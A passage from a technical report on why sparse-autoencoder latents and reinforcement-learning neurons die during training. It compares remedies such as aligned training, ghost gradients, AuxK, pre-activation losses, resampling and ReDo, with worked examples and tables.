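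Changing the optimiser is another option. Muon rescales the update to a weight matrix so that all of the update's main directions get steps of about the same size. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) trained a related type of autoencoder on a small Qwen language model and found that training sometimes converged up to five times faster with Muon than with Adam.

Muon's rescaling could limit deaths from large steps. If every direction gets a step of size η, the vector of pre-activation changes on an input x has norm at most η‖x‖. This limit applies to all the latents together, whereas Adam can move every one of them by its maximum at the same time. But Muon can't revive a dead latent, because a latent with zero gradient has a row of zeros in the matrix Muon rescales, and that row stays at zero. Faster convergence isn't evidence of fewer deaths, so anyone who switches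 to Muon should still count dead latents.

### Keeping the encoder and decoder aligned

A latent's encoder direction wᵢ determines when it fires, and its decoder direction dᵢ determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Nothing in the standard loss requires the two directions to agree. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measured this agreement by the inner product wᵢ·dᵢ. In every type of SAE they examined, the values formed two groups, one of well-aligned latents and one near zero. Latents with higher values were more likely to reappear in a second SAE (correlation 0.65) and somewhat easier to interpret (0.32).

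Their method fixes the inner product at 1 for every latent. Training adjusts a free vector a, and the encoder direction is

w = a + d · (1 − a·d) / ‖d‖²

With aligned training, if an input contains a latent's decoder direction with strength s, that part alone raises the latent's pre-activation by exactly s, because the inner product of the encoder and decoder directions is one. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, which gives the same inner product at first if the decoder directions have length one, but training can then change it. Aligned training also rules out latents like those in the ultralow-density cluster. Those latents shared an encoder direction but had random-looking decoder directions, so their inner products should mostly have been close to zero.

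Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on the language models Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. About 20% of latents were dead in standard ReLU SAEs, but almost none were dead with aligned training. Aligned training also reduced deaths in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,000 latents. Reconstruction generally improved, and SAEs trained with different random seeds learned more similar dictionaries.

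Brzozowski and Chung also tested p-annealing, which gradually changes the L1 penalty into one closer to a count of active latents. P-annealing alone left about 27% of latents dead, and adding aligned training reduced this to almost zero.

The constraint can't guarantee that a latent fires. Take the dead latent from the start of this report, with w = (−0.1, 0.5) and d = (0, 1). Aligned training would change w to (−0.1, 1), but the pre-activations on (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1) would be 0, −1 and −2, so the latent would still be dead and have a zero gradient. Subtracting the mean input, (10, 0), would let it fire on the first input. Both language models tested come from families with few dead latents, so we don't yet know how aligned training performs on models such as AlphaFold3.

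### An adaptive penalty for correlated features

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace dead latents to decoder directions that are too similar. For a fixed decoder, each input has a set of activations that minimizes the loss. If two decoder directions are almost the same, a tiny change in the input can change which of the two latents should fire to minimize it. The encoder, a single linear layer followed by a ReLU, can't reproduce such abrupt switches. Some latents then end up with negative pre-activations on every input, which Chaudhry and colleagues call feature starvation.

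Their bound on how abruptly the best activations can change is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the active decoder directions. This eigenvalue is 1 for two directions at right angles and 0.01 for two with a cosine similarity of 0.99, so this part of the bound is 100 times larger in the second case.

Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net, changes the penalty to

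λ₁ Σᵢ uᵢzᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢ zᵢ²

The squared term is smaller when similar latents split an activation between them. If two identical latents have to supply a total activation of 1, the term is 1 when one latent supplies all of it and 0.5 when each supplies half. This can keep both latents alive, but the SAE then has two latents for one feature.

The squared term also adds 2λ₂ to the smallest eigenvalue. Chaudhry and colleagues set λ₂ to 0.0001 on Llama 3.1 8B, so an eigenvalue of 0.01 would rise only to 0.0102. At that setting, the term makes much difference only for latents that are almost exact copies of each other.

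Each latent's weight uᵢ is the square root of the ratio between a reference activity and the latent's own average activity, limited to between 0.01 and 10. The reference is the average activity of the most active 5% of latents. A latent with 1% of the reference activity therefore gets the maximum weight, ten times that of a latent at the reference level. To avoid killing new latents, training starts with equal weights and phases in the adaptive ones.

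These weights penalise rare latents the most, so it is hard to see how they would keep those latents alive. Chaudhry and colleagues partly credit the method's success to stronger penalties on highly active latents, but their formula gives those latents the weakest penalties. The lower death rates are therefore better established than the explanation for them.

The table compares the method with the other design changes. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reconstructs.

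| Change | What it alters | Test | Dead latents | Reconstruction or feature quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive elastic net instead of TopK | Penalty | Artificial data, correlated features, about 16 active | 97.7% → 40.9% | Explained variance 0.47 → 0.51 |
| | | Pythia 70M, about 16 active | 2.3% → 6.6% | 0.68 → 0.63 |
| | | Pythia 70M, about 32 active | 13.9% → 1.3% | 0.76 → 0.72 |
| | | Llama 3.1 8B, about 32 active | 88.0% → 55.4% | 0.51 → 0.20 |
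| | | Llama 3.1 8B, about 128 active | 80.3% → 39.3% | 0.66 → 0.47 |
| Aligned training | Encoder weights | Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B | About 20% → almost none | Better reconstruction, more consistent across seeds |
| L1 with warm-up | Timing of the penalty | *SynthSAEBench* | None | Generally poor match to true features |
| JumpReLU | A threshold for each latent | *SynthSAEBench* | Few | Similar to BatchTopK |
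| Matryoshka | Also reconstructs from parts of the dictionary | *SynthSAEBench*, 15 active | More than BatchTopK | Best match overall, but worse at this target |

The adaptive elastic net usually left fewer latents dead, but it reconstructed both language models' activations less accurately, especially Llama's, where it missed 80% of the variance with about 32 active latents. The TopK SAEs it was compared with lacked the extra loss term for dead latents that TopK SAEs commonly use. Chaudhry and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the additional live latents.

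The result on artificial data may be partly due to an offset. Chaudhry and colleagues made the features similar by adding the same vector to all of them, so that any two had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. If each input contains 16 features, all positive and equally strong, the shared parts add up to a constant of length 15.2, while the rest has a length of about 1.3, which gives an offset of 12. The formula from Simon and colleagues predicts that about 96% of the latents in the TopK SAE are dead before training starts. Repeating the experiment with the mean subtracted would show how many deaths are due to the correlations themselves.

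### Changes that work in game-playing agents

Several changes that keep neurons active in agents reduce the number of inputs per neuron, as the step-size rule would suggest. In agents that play from images, the encoder produces a grid of numbers for each filter, and the network usually flattens these grids into one list for the next layer. With 32 filters and a grid of 11 by 11, each neuron in that layer has 3,872 inputs. Global average pooling replaces each grid with its average, which reduces the number of inputs to 32.

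In *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar and Castro (2025) found that most dormant neurons in enlarged Atari agents were after the encoder. Enlarging only the connection between the encoder and the next layer hurt performance about as much as enlarging the whole network to the same number of weights. With pooling, fewer neurons were dormant and the agents scored higher. *Impoola* (2025), which used a different training method and different games, also found that dormant neurons were especially common in the layer after the encoder's flattened output.

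Norton's agents with random encoders fit this pattern. The layer with 3,136 inputs lost a median of 75% of its units, compared with 27% for the next layer, which had 64 inputs. But with a trained encoder, the two layers kept almost the same number of units, so fan-in can't be the only factor.

An SAE can't use pooling, because it has to reconstruct every dimension of the activation vector. Averaging over dimensions would throw away the differences between them, and averaging over tokens would mix up what the model represents at each position.

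Removing some of the weights also reduces the number of inputs per neuron. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents to control simulated bodies, using networks from which they had removed random weights once, before training. These networks already used layer normalisation. The share of dormant neurons rose during training in large dense networks, which kept all their weights, but stayed low in large sparse ones. Resetting the large networks during training improved performance in the dense ones but not the sparse ones, which suggests that the sparse ones had kept their plasticity. In networks of the standard size, removing many weights hurt performance.

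Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, tested two methods on agents that learn several tasks at once. One gradually removes the smallest weights, and the other keeps a fixed number of connections and regularly rewires them. Both reduced dormancy and often improved performance, but the benefit depended on the architecture. Todorov and colleagues treat the link between dormancy and performance only as a correlation.

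Sparse weights, as distinct from an SAE's sparse activations, would still leave each latent with a single direction in the encoder, but would make that direction harder to detect. Suppose a latent's encoder matches a feature spread over all 768 dimensions, and the other activity is equally strong in every dimension. Keeping a random 10% of the weights reduces the signal to about 10% of its original size but the noise only to about 32%, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by more than two thirds. Sparse decoder weights would do more damage, because a latent could no longer represent a feature that uses all the dimensions.

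Other changes act on the activation function. Layer normalisation just before the ReLU protects units well, but in an SAE it would make each latent's activation depend on the other latents. In an SAE with only two latents, a pre-activation of 3 becomes 1 if the other latent's is 1, but −1 if the other's is 5, and the ReLU then outputs zero. A pre-activation of 30 also becomes 1 if the other's is 1, so the same activation could mean that a feature is strongly present in one input and weakly present in another.

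The concatenated ReLU gives each unit two outputs, max(0, p) and max(0, −p). One of them is positive unless p is exactly zero, so the unit almost always gets a gradient. In a ReLU SAE, however, half of all outputs would be active on every input, which is too many for a sparse code. TopK could limit the number of active outputs, but each encoder direction would still have to serve two latents that respond to opposite patterns, and a model's features need not come in such pairs. If a large offset keeps p around −10 on every input, the SAE also gets one latent that never fires and another that always fires.

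The simplest way to give an SAE's encoder the smaller updates of a pooled or sparse layer is to lower its learning rate and leave its weights in place. In Norton's agents, a lower learning rate in one layer kept more units alive but did not improve learning, so the SAE's reconstruction and latent quality need checking as well as its number of dead latents.

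## Extra loss terms that reach dead latents

The standard loss gives a dead latent no gradient, so it can come back only if other parts of the SAE change, such as the shared bias or competing latents. Researchers have tried three extra loss terms that train dead latents directly. Ghost gradients and AuxK train dead latents to predict the live latents' reconstruction error, while the pre-activation loss raises the pre-activation of any latent that is off. The three methods reach different dead latents, and none guarantees that a revived latent represents a feature.

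The dead latent from the earlier example, with w = (−0.1, 0.5) and d = (0, 1), can illustrate all three. Its pre-activations on (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1) are −0.5, −1 and −1.5. On (10, 1), the live latents leave an error of (0, 1), which equals d, so the dead latent could correct the error if it fired.

### Ghost gradients

Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic proposed ghost gradients in January 2024. Each training step works as follows:

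1. Compute the reconstruction error e = x − x̂ as usual.
2. Run a second pass with only the dead latents, meaning those that have not fired for 2 million tokens. Replace the ReLU with an exponential, so that latent i outputs exp(pᵢ), and add up the decoder directions with these weights to get a vector g.
3. Multiply g by a factor s that makes it half as long as e.
4. Multiply the squared error ‖e − sg‖² by a factor r that makes it as large as the ordinary reconstruction error.
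5. Add the result to the loss.

The method treats s and r as constants when it computes gradients. The gradient for a dead latent's pre-activation is then

−2 · r · s · exp(pᵢ) · dᵢ·(e − sg)

The slope of an exponential is positive everywhere, so a negative pre-activation no longer blocks the gradient. In the example, the scaled output on (10, 1) is (0, 0.5), which leaves (0, 0.5) unexplained. The squared error is 0.25, so r is 4 and the gradient is −2 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −2. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step of gradient descent on this input raises the pre-activation from −0.5 to about −0.3. After three steps, the pre-activation is positive and the latent fires.

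Step 3 deliberately makes the output too short, so that lengthening it would reduce the error. The latents can only lengthen it by raising their pre-activations. This works if the output points in roughly the right direction. With a single dead latent, the gradient raises the pre-activation only if the cosine similarity between dᵢ and e is above 0.5, which is almost never true of a random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The pre-activation should therefore fall at first, while the decoder direction turns towards the error, and rise later.

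Jermyn and Templeton found that SAEs trained this way had very few dead latents, often none. With the same number of live latents, these SAEs did at least as well as SAEs trained with resampling, which gives dead latents new weights. The second pass roughly doubled the compute, but Jermyn and Templeton thought this was often worthwhile, because more than half of the latents in very large SAEs could die even with resampling.

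### How ghost gradients fell out of use

A month later, Anthropic reported a bug that had marked every latent as dead for the first part of training, so the ghost term applied to all of them. Fixing the bug made the ordinary training loss worse, so some of the benefit had come from an extra early gradient for latents that were not dead. Anthropic also reported that ghost gradients were a big improvement on one-layer language models but made little difference in first experiments on larger ones, and that it did not understand well when or why they helped.

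The interpretability team at Google DeepMind replicated the method in 2024 and found that it did worse than resampling. Multiplying the ghost term by the proportion of dead latents made the method competitive. A likely reason is that, without this scaling, step 4 makes the term as large as the whole reconstruction error even if only ten of 10,000 latents are dead. The team still saw no compelling reason to switch and kept resampling as its default.

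In March 2024, Anthropic wrote that several of its earlier improvements no longer helped meaningfully because bug fixes and other training changes had superseded them. It also added notes to its January and February posts to say that its views on ghost gradients had changed. By April, Anthropic used neither ghost gradients nor resampling. Fewer than 1% of its latents were dead at the end of training, and neither method had lowered the loss. Anthropic now let the decoder vectors vary in length, initialized the encoder as the decoder's transpose, and phased in the sparsity penalty over the first 5% of training.

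Dead latents reappeared a month later in the much larger SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. By January 2025, Anthropic was again using an extra loss term, the pre-activation loss.

### AuxK

Gao and colleagues developed AuxK for TopK SAEs as a relative of ghost gradients. It treats a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. On each input, it takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them to build a reconstruction ê of the error e. The extra term is

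α‖e − ê‖²

with α typically 1/32. AuxK reuses the pre-activations from the main pass, so it adds only about 10% to the compute.

Gao and colleagues found that training was not very sensitive to α or to the number of dead latents selected. Adam probably explains part of this, because it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's usual size. A dead latent gets its gradient only from AuxK, so halving α halves both the gradient and its usual size, and the step hardly changes.

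AuxK trains dead latents to respond to inputs where the reconstruction is missing something, and this can lower their pre-activations as well as raise them. If AuxK selects a single dead latent with a positive pre-activation, the gradient pulls that pre-activation towards d·e, the error's component along the latent's direction. Suppose a latent has a pre-activation of 0.9 and always ranks just behind a competitor at 1.0. On an input where the error's component is 0.2, AuxK lowers the pre-activation towards 0.2, and the latent falls further behind. On an input where the component is 1.5, AuxK raises the pre-activation, and the latent may enter the top k.

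The 10-million-token window lasts only 76 training steps in most of Gao and colleagues' experiments, which used 131,072 tokens per batch. A useful latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing for that long. AuxK can then train it on errors unrelated to its concept. Gao and colleagues therefore describe one firing in 10 million tokens as, in some sense, the lowest density their latents can have, though the small α may permit lower ones.

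It is hard to say how much AuxK reduces dead latents by itself. In tests with 2 million latents on GPT-2, Gao and colleagues attributed most of the reduction to combining AuxK with initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so AuxK alone does not explain why only 7% of latents were dead on GPT-4. *Explanations that Transfer* reports a direct comparison on Gemini embeddings, where AuxK cut the number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38.

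### Where AuxK stops working

AuxK normally applies a ReLU to the dead latents before it reconstructs the error. A latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input then outputs zero in the auxiliary reconstruction too, and gets no gradient. AuxK therefore doesn't update the example latent, even though its decoder direction exactly matches the error on (10, 1).

Leaving out the ReLU would let a gradient through, but it would also reward the latent for subtracting its direction, which it can never do in the main reconstruction. For example, if the error on (10, −1) is (0, −1), the latent's pre-activation of −1.5 would give an auxiliary output of (0, −1.5), which is already close to the error.

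Simon and colleagues tested AuxK on artificial data with an offset of γ = 20. Dead-by-TopK latents revived about as fast without it, even though those are the latents it reaches. Its clearest effect was to prevent most of the early rise in the number of dead-by-ReLU latents, which otherwise occurs as some shrinking live latents drop below zero. It did this by keeping latents above zero while it could still reach them. It did not speed up the later, slow decline in that number or noticeably help the shared bias learn the mean.

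The benefit therefore depends on the offset γ. When γ is between 10 and 20, a large share of the latents that stay dead-by-ReLU died during training, so preventing those deaths can determine whether latents recover fully or stay dead permanently. When γ is 30 or more, most of the latents that stay dead-by-ReLU were dead from the start.

One result fits this account less well. At γ = 40, the formula for untrained SAEs puts about 46% of latents in the dead-by-ReLU group, yet an SAE with AuxK ended up with about as few dead latents as a mean-centred one. The AuxK SAE took around 800,000 steps to get there, whereas the centred SAE had almost no dead latents throughout. Simon and colleagues attribute the late recovery to the extra gradient AuxK gives to otherwise stuck latents. AuxK's limitation may therefore be partly that it works slowly, at least on artificial data.

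On real models, at least 75% of latents stayed dead in the worst cases despite AuxK. In layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, the dead share levelled off near 25% with AuxK, compared with about 75% without countermeasures. The formula predicts that 30% of latents in such a layer start out dead-by-ReLU, or 16% if the data have tails as heavy as those in layer 29. A plateau near 25% is roughly consistent with AuxK reviving the other dead latents but not these, though the agreement may be partly luck.

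AuxK also ranks latents, selecting the dead ones with the highest pre-activations. When the offset is large, these are the same few hundred latents on almost every input. Applying the TopK formula to a dictionary of 8,192 latents with γ = 8 and k = 64 suggests that an AuxK term that selects 512 latents per input initially reaches only about 18% of the latents. It reaches more as the higher-ranked ones start firing.

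### A push on every silent latent

The pre-activation loss from Anthropic's January 2025 recipe does not use the reconstruction error. For JumpReLU latents with thresholds θᵢ, it adds

λ_P Σᵢ max(0, θᵢ − pᵢ) · ‖dᵢ‖

with λ_P = 0.000003. Anthropic's formula has the latent's output in place of pᵢ, but the output of an inactive latent is always zero, and the name of the loss suggests that it acts on the pre-activation.

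On every input where the latent is off, the gradient for its encoder direction is −λ_P‖dᵢ‖x. Averaged over the data, this pushes every dead latent's encoder direction towards the mean activation vector, regardless of which features the dictionary is missing. According to Anthropic, a push in the opposite direction produced the ultralow-density cluster.

An extra loss term can revive a dead latent even if its gradient contains no information about the reconstruction error. The mean of the three example inputs is (10, 0), so the loss raises only the first encoder weight. When that weight has risen from −0.1 to −0.04, the pre-activations are 0.1, −0.4 and −0.9. With a threshold of zero, the latent fires only on (10, 1), the input whose error it can reduce, and the reconstruction loss can train it from there. This works because the second weight already distinguishes the inputs. If it were zero,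 the latent would start firing on all three inputs at once.

The term also pushes live latents whenever they are inactive. A latent that fires on one input in 1,000 gets the push on the other 999, so a strong push would overwhelm the reconstruction loss. Anthropic therefore recommends making λ_P smaller than the other loss weights by a factor of the typical density. It calls the term extremely helpful in reducing dead latents but gives no numbers comparing results with and without it.

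| Method | Dead latents it reaches | Source of the push | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost gradients | All, but the gradient is tiny if the pre-activation is far below that of other dead latents | Reconstruction error | About 100% |
| AuxK | Those with a positive pre-activation that rank high enough among the dead latents on some input | Reconstruction error | About 10% |
| Pre-activation loss | All | Average activation vector | Very little, since it needs no second reconstruction |

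### Choosing the right error

The Matryoshka SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* have 4,096 latents. They produce separate reconstructions from the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents and from all 4,096, and each reconstruction has its own error that could be used to train dead latents. Standard AuxK trains every dead latent on the error of the full SAE.

Suppose an input contains a common feature with strength 5, and latent number 3,000 represents it. The full SAE reconstructs the feature, so the full error contains almost none of it. But the first 128 latents don't reconstruct it at all. A dead latent among them should learn this feature, but standard AuxK doesn't train it to do so.

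The variant in *SynthSAEBench* computes a separate error for each of the four reconstructions. It trains the dead latents among the first 128 on the first error, those from 129 to 512 on the second, and so on. It also shrinks the term for a group with few dead latents, much like Google DeepMind's correction to ghost gradients. Compared with standard AuxK, the variant left fewer dead latents and gave better SAEs overall. The difference was largest when few latents were active per input, although some latents still died.

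### What a revived latent learns

Ideally, a dead latent learns a feature that no live latent represents. But the reconstruction error also contains features whose latents missed the top k on a given input, features that the live latents reconstruct too weakly, and noise. Fitting any of these lowers the auxiliary loss, and a latent that starts firing as a result no longer counts as dead.

Weak reconstruction is a particular problem for ghost gradients in SAEs with an L1 penalty. The penalty makes each activation λ/2 too small, so with λ = 0.5 the error contains every active latent's direction, scaled by 0.25. A dead latent can fit this error by becoming a copy of a live latent that is often active. The main loss would not remove the copy, because the reconstruction gain from slightly more activation exactly offsets the extra penalty.

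TopK SAEs have no such penalty, so their activations should not be systematically too small. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the decoder and the set of active latents, then searching for the activations that best reconstructed each input. These were larger on average than the encoder's activations in ReLU SAEs, but not in TopK SAEs. The error that AuxK trains on therefore has no systematic part caused by activations that are too small.

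Some of the error may have no structure to learn. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for how the error on GPT-4 varies with the number of latents and k. One term in it does not shrink as latents are added. For 1 million latents and k = 32, the formula gives an error of about 36% of the variance, and 20 percentage points of that would remain with any number of latents. They suggest unstructured noise as one explanation. But this term shrinks as k rises, so some of it probably comes from features the SAE leaves out because only k latents can be active on each input.

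The best evidence that revived latents can learn missed features comes from the Matryoshka variant. It was tested on artificial data whose true features are known, and the SAEs with fewer dead latents also scored better against those features. The setting was favourable, though, because the data had 16,384 features and the SAE only 4,096 latents, so there was always a missed feature for a revived latent to learn.

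Fitting leftover error can go wrong, as it did for the matching pursuit SAEs in *SynthSAEBench*, which pick each active latent to fit the remaining error. When the benchmark packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so they overlapped more, the other SAEs explained less of the variance, but the matching pursuit SAEs explained more, even though their latents matched the true features less well. Evidently they had learned to exploit accidental overlaps. This is only an analogy for AuxK, which uses the error during training but leaves the SAE with an ordinary linear encoder.

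The evidence from language models is indirect. In Wang and colleagues' SAEs with 1 million latents, an extra loss term left fewer dead latents than Active Subspace Initialization did, but reconstruction was worse, so the additional live latents can't have contributed much. In *Explanations that Transfer*, the researchers tried to interpret only latents that fired on at least five documents and five queries. With BGE, another embedding model, 2,379 of 3,072 latents met this requirement and one other. A latent can stop counting as dead after firing once, so a fall from 2,713 dead latents to 38 doesn't mean that 2,675 more latents are interpretable.

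None of these experiments tracks the revived latents separately. One could record which latents AuxK has trained and later compare them with latents that never died. Revived latents that copy another live latent would have a decoder direction close to that latent's. Those that fit noise would probably fire on inputs with nothing in common and change from one random seed to the next.

### Why agents lack a comparable target

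Plasticity researchers mostly reset silent units or regularise the network. Some of their methods can change a dead unit's weights but, much like the pre-activation loss, don't direct it toward a useful feature. L2 regularisation, for example, shrinks the weights. If the unit's bias is zero, this scales all its pre-activations by the same factor, so negative ones stay negative. Layer normalisation before the ReLU gives a dead unit a gradient because its pre-activation affects the normalised values of the other units.

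AuxK can do more because an SAE's task is unusually simple. The correct output is the activation vector x, which is fully known and does not change. Each latent adds a multiple of its decoder direction to the output, so the error x − x̂ is what a further latent should add. The error changes as other latents learn, but only because the reconstruction x̂ changes.

An agent that estimates future reward has a less reliable error than a sparse autoencoder. Suppose the agent values an action at 10, receives a reward of 1, and values what follows at 8 after discounting. The target is 9, so the error is −1. If later training corrects the 8 to 10, the target becomes 11 and the error becomes +1. A dormant neuron trained on the first error would have learned to lower an estimate that was already too low. The error is also a single number for the action taken, and a neuron in an early layer affects it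 only through all the layers after it, so the error doesn't provide a target for that neuron's output.

The training target is a bigger obstacle to using AuxK on dormant neurons than the type of network is. Sokar and colleagues trained an agent with many dormant neurons to imitate a better agent, so the targets came from outside the network. In a similar setting, a version of AuxK could train the dormant neurons in the last hidden layer to predict the remaining error, using their output weights as decoder directions.

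## Giving dead units new weights

Extra loss terms change a dead latent's weights gradually, while a reset replaces them in one step. When researchers reset a neuron in an agent, they give it random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so it has no effect at first. In an SAE, they usually set the reset latent's encoder and decoder directions from an input that the SAE reconstructs badly, so the latent changes the output immediately.

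### Resets in agents and continual learning

In Atari agents, ReDo checks for dormant neurons every 1,000 training updates, using dormancy scores from a batch of 64 inputs. It redraws their incoming weights from the distribution used at the start of training and sets their outgoing weights to zero. The reset doesn't change the network's output when τ = 0 and changes it only slightly when τ = 0.1. Sokar and colleagues also tried random outgoing weights, but these disturbed the output and lowered scores. Resetting randomly chosen neurons, or the most active ones, made performance collapse.

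ReDo helped most in agents that made many updates per step of play. With the number of updates held fixed, an agent with ReDo did almost as well after 2.5 million frames as an agent with 10 million frames and fewer updates per frame. Across 17 games, ReDo also beat weight decay and periodic resets of a whole layer. The effective rank of the last hidden layer rose only from 449 to 471 in the one game where it was measured. ReDo did not help on four tasks with simulated bodies, possibly because the networks had capacity to spare. When the networks were half as wide on one of these tasks, ReDo raised the score from 3,964 to 4,472, but the margins of error overlapped.

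Continual backpropagation, from Dohare and colleagues, replaces a small fraction of units after every training example. It picks the units with the lowest utility, a running average of a unit's activation multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, which makes its utility zero, so the method protects it from replacement for a fixed number of steps. Unlike ordinary training, continual backpropagation appeared to maintain plasticity indefinitely. Sokar and colleagues got similar results when they used the utility score instead of the dormancy score with the same reset schedule.

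Both methods compare a unit with others in its layer. Farias and Jozefiak (2024), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, compare each unit with its own past. They record how many examples usually pass between two firings of a neuron, and reset the neuron if its current silence is longer than almost all of its earlier ones. The only setting is η, the probability below which a silence counts as too long. For a neuron that fires independently on a fraction p of examples, the limit is about

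ln(1/η) / p

With η = 0.01, the limit is about 7 examples for a neuron that fires on half of all examples (calculated exactly, because p is so high) and about 4,600 for one that fires on 1 in 1,000. Farias and Jozefiak prove that a limit of this kind is the best way to detect a dead neuron if late detection is penalised. Using the same limit for two neurons does worse, and the disadvantage grows without bound as their firing rates move apart. In the paper's experiments, the method beat other resets and regularisers on four standard problems and was less sensitive to the choice of hyperparameter.

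They also studied a single ReLU neuron whose targets an adversary picks after seeing its starting weights. Gradient descent can then leave a lasting error, even with L2 regularisation. With idealised resets, the average excess loss over T steps shrinks in proportion to d² ln T / T, where d is the number of inputs.

Gradient-guided resets use gradients to choose which neurons to reset. In an SAE with the standard loss, He and Liu's rule would select the same latents as a count of firings. A rule based on average gradient size would be worse for SAEs, because a latent gets a gradient only when it fires, and one that rarely fires would score low for that reason alone.

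Resets may not be the best remedy, even in agents. Klein and colleagues reviewed about 50 methods and found that general-purpose regularisation often outperformed methods designed to preserve plasticity.

### Resampling in SAEs

The resampling procedure of Bricken and colleagues ran four times in a training run of 1 million steps, at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000:

1. Find the latents that haven't fired in the last 12,500 steps. At 8,192 inputs per step, that is about 102 million inputs.
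2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random sample of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each of these inputs a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw an input with these probabilities, scale it to length one and use it as the decoder direction.
5. Use the same input as the encoder direction, scaled to 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder directions, and set the latent's own constant to zero.
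6. Reset Adam's running averages for all the changed weights.

Two SAE papers use simpler versions. Both take the new directions from the reconstruction error x − x̂ instead of the input x. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) limits each decoder direction to a few fixed dimensions to save memory. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) uses SAEs to compare what different language and vision models represent.

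| Method | Units it replaces | New incoming weights | New outgoing weights | Optimiser state | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDo | Dormancy score at or below τ | Random | Zero | No reset in the basic algorithm | Every 1,000 updates in Atari agents |
| Continual backpropagation | Lowest utility, after a protected period | Random | Zero | No reset in the basic algorithm | A small fraction after every example |
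| Self-normalised resets | Silent for unusually long by their own standard | Random | Zero | No reset in the basic algorithm | Whenever a unit passes its limit |
| Bricken and colleagues | No firing in about 102 million inputs | A badly reconstructed input, at 0.2 times the usual length | The same input, at length one | Reset | Four times in the first 10% of training |
| Mendoza-Smith | Fewer than 5 firings in 256,000 inputs | A copy of the decoder direction | The largest error in the current batch | No reset described | Every 1,000 of 5,000 steps, unless over 80% are dead |
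| Bangachev and colleagues | No firing since the last check | The error on a random input, at length 0.1 | The same error, at length one | No reset described | At regular intervals in the first 80% of training |

Bricken and colleagues found that resampling lowered the total loss and produced more latents that were likely to be interpretable, compared with both no resampling and a random redraw of the weights. They don't report the size of these gains.

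Their test for dead latents misses the ultralow-density cluster. Latents in that cluster fired on roughly 1 input in 10 million, so each would fire about ten times in 102 million inputs and keep its weights. Mendoza-Smith's test, which flags latents that fire fewer than five times in 256,000 inputs, would catch them, but it also catches useful latents. A latent that fires on 1 input in 100,000 has an 88% chance of being flagged.

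In Mendoza-Smith's standard SAE with 4,096 latents, only 0.6% were silent on 5,000 held-out tokens. A latent that fires on 1 token in 100,000 would be silent on that sample 95% of the time, so the SAE must have had very few latents that rare. Resampling may have overwritten them, or the SAE may never have learned them, because a concept that rare would occur only about twice in the 200,000 training tokens. Mendoza-Smith doesn't report results without resampling.

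The 80% rule would also prevent resampling where it is most needed. On AlphaFold3 without centring, about 98% of latents start out dead, so resampling would not begin unless other changes first revived many of them.

### Why the outgoing weights differ

Giving a reset unit zero outgoing weights keeps an agent's current behaviour unchanged. The agent's training targets and new data depend on its own output, so a sudden change in that output can disrupt both. An SAE's inputs and targets come from a fixed model, so a temporary increase in its error does not affect the data it later trains on.

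A zero decoder direction is also awkward in an SAE. If decoder directions must have length one, it is impossible. If their lengths are free, the latent can learn, but only under a condition. Let e = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error. With dᵢ = 0 and a penalty of λzᵢ‖dᵢ‖, a small decoder direction lowers the loss only if

‖average of zᵢe‖ / (average of zᵢ) > λ/2

A random encoder direction fires on many unrelated inputs, whose errors point in different directions and mostly cancel out. The left-hand side may then be too small to move the decoder away from zero. This follows from the loss function, but none of the SAE work above tests a zero decoder.

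Starting from a badly reconstructed input avoids the problem because the latent immediately has a direction that can reduce an error. The small encoder in Bricken and colleagues' method is meant to limit interference with the rest of the SAE. Suppose the live encoder directions have length 1, as does an input after subtracting b. A new latent pointing at this input fires with activation 0.2. If the live latents reconstruct 70% of the input and the remaining error points in the same direction as the input, the new latent reduces the error from 0.3 to 0.1.

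A small encoder is riskier in a TopK SAE. A new latent with an encoder of length 0.1, as in Bangachev and colleagues' method, might have a pre-activation of 0.3 on its own example. If the k-th largest pre-activation for that example is 0.5, the latent doesn't fire, gets no gradient and stays dead. Mendoza-Smith's full-length encoder makes this less likely, but the latent then affects the output more strongly.

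### Random weights on uncentred activations

A random redraw has a further problem if the activations have a large offset γ. The new encoder direction is as likely to point away from the mean as the old one was at the start of training, so the formula from Simon and colleagues applies again. At γ = 8, about 30% of the redrawn latents are dead-by-ReLU, the same share as initially. By symmetry, another 30% have a positive pre-activation on every input, which leaves only about 40% that are positive on some inputs and negative on others. These figures are inferred from the formula, not measured, and assume zero biases and normally distributed signals.

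Repeated redraws would help in a ReLU SAE, but much less in a TopK SAE. If each redraw in a ReLU SAE leaves 30% of the redrawn latents dead, about 9% are still dead after two redraws and 3% after three. For a TopK SAE with k = 64 and 8,192 latents, the formula gives 97% still dead after each redraw, so 74% would still be dead after ten. The TopK figure is less certain because it assumes that the competing latents still have random weights, and training changes both those weights and the pre-activation needed to enter the top k.

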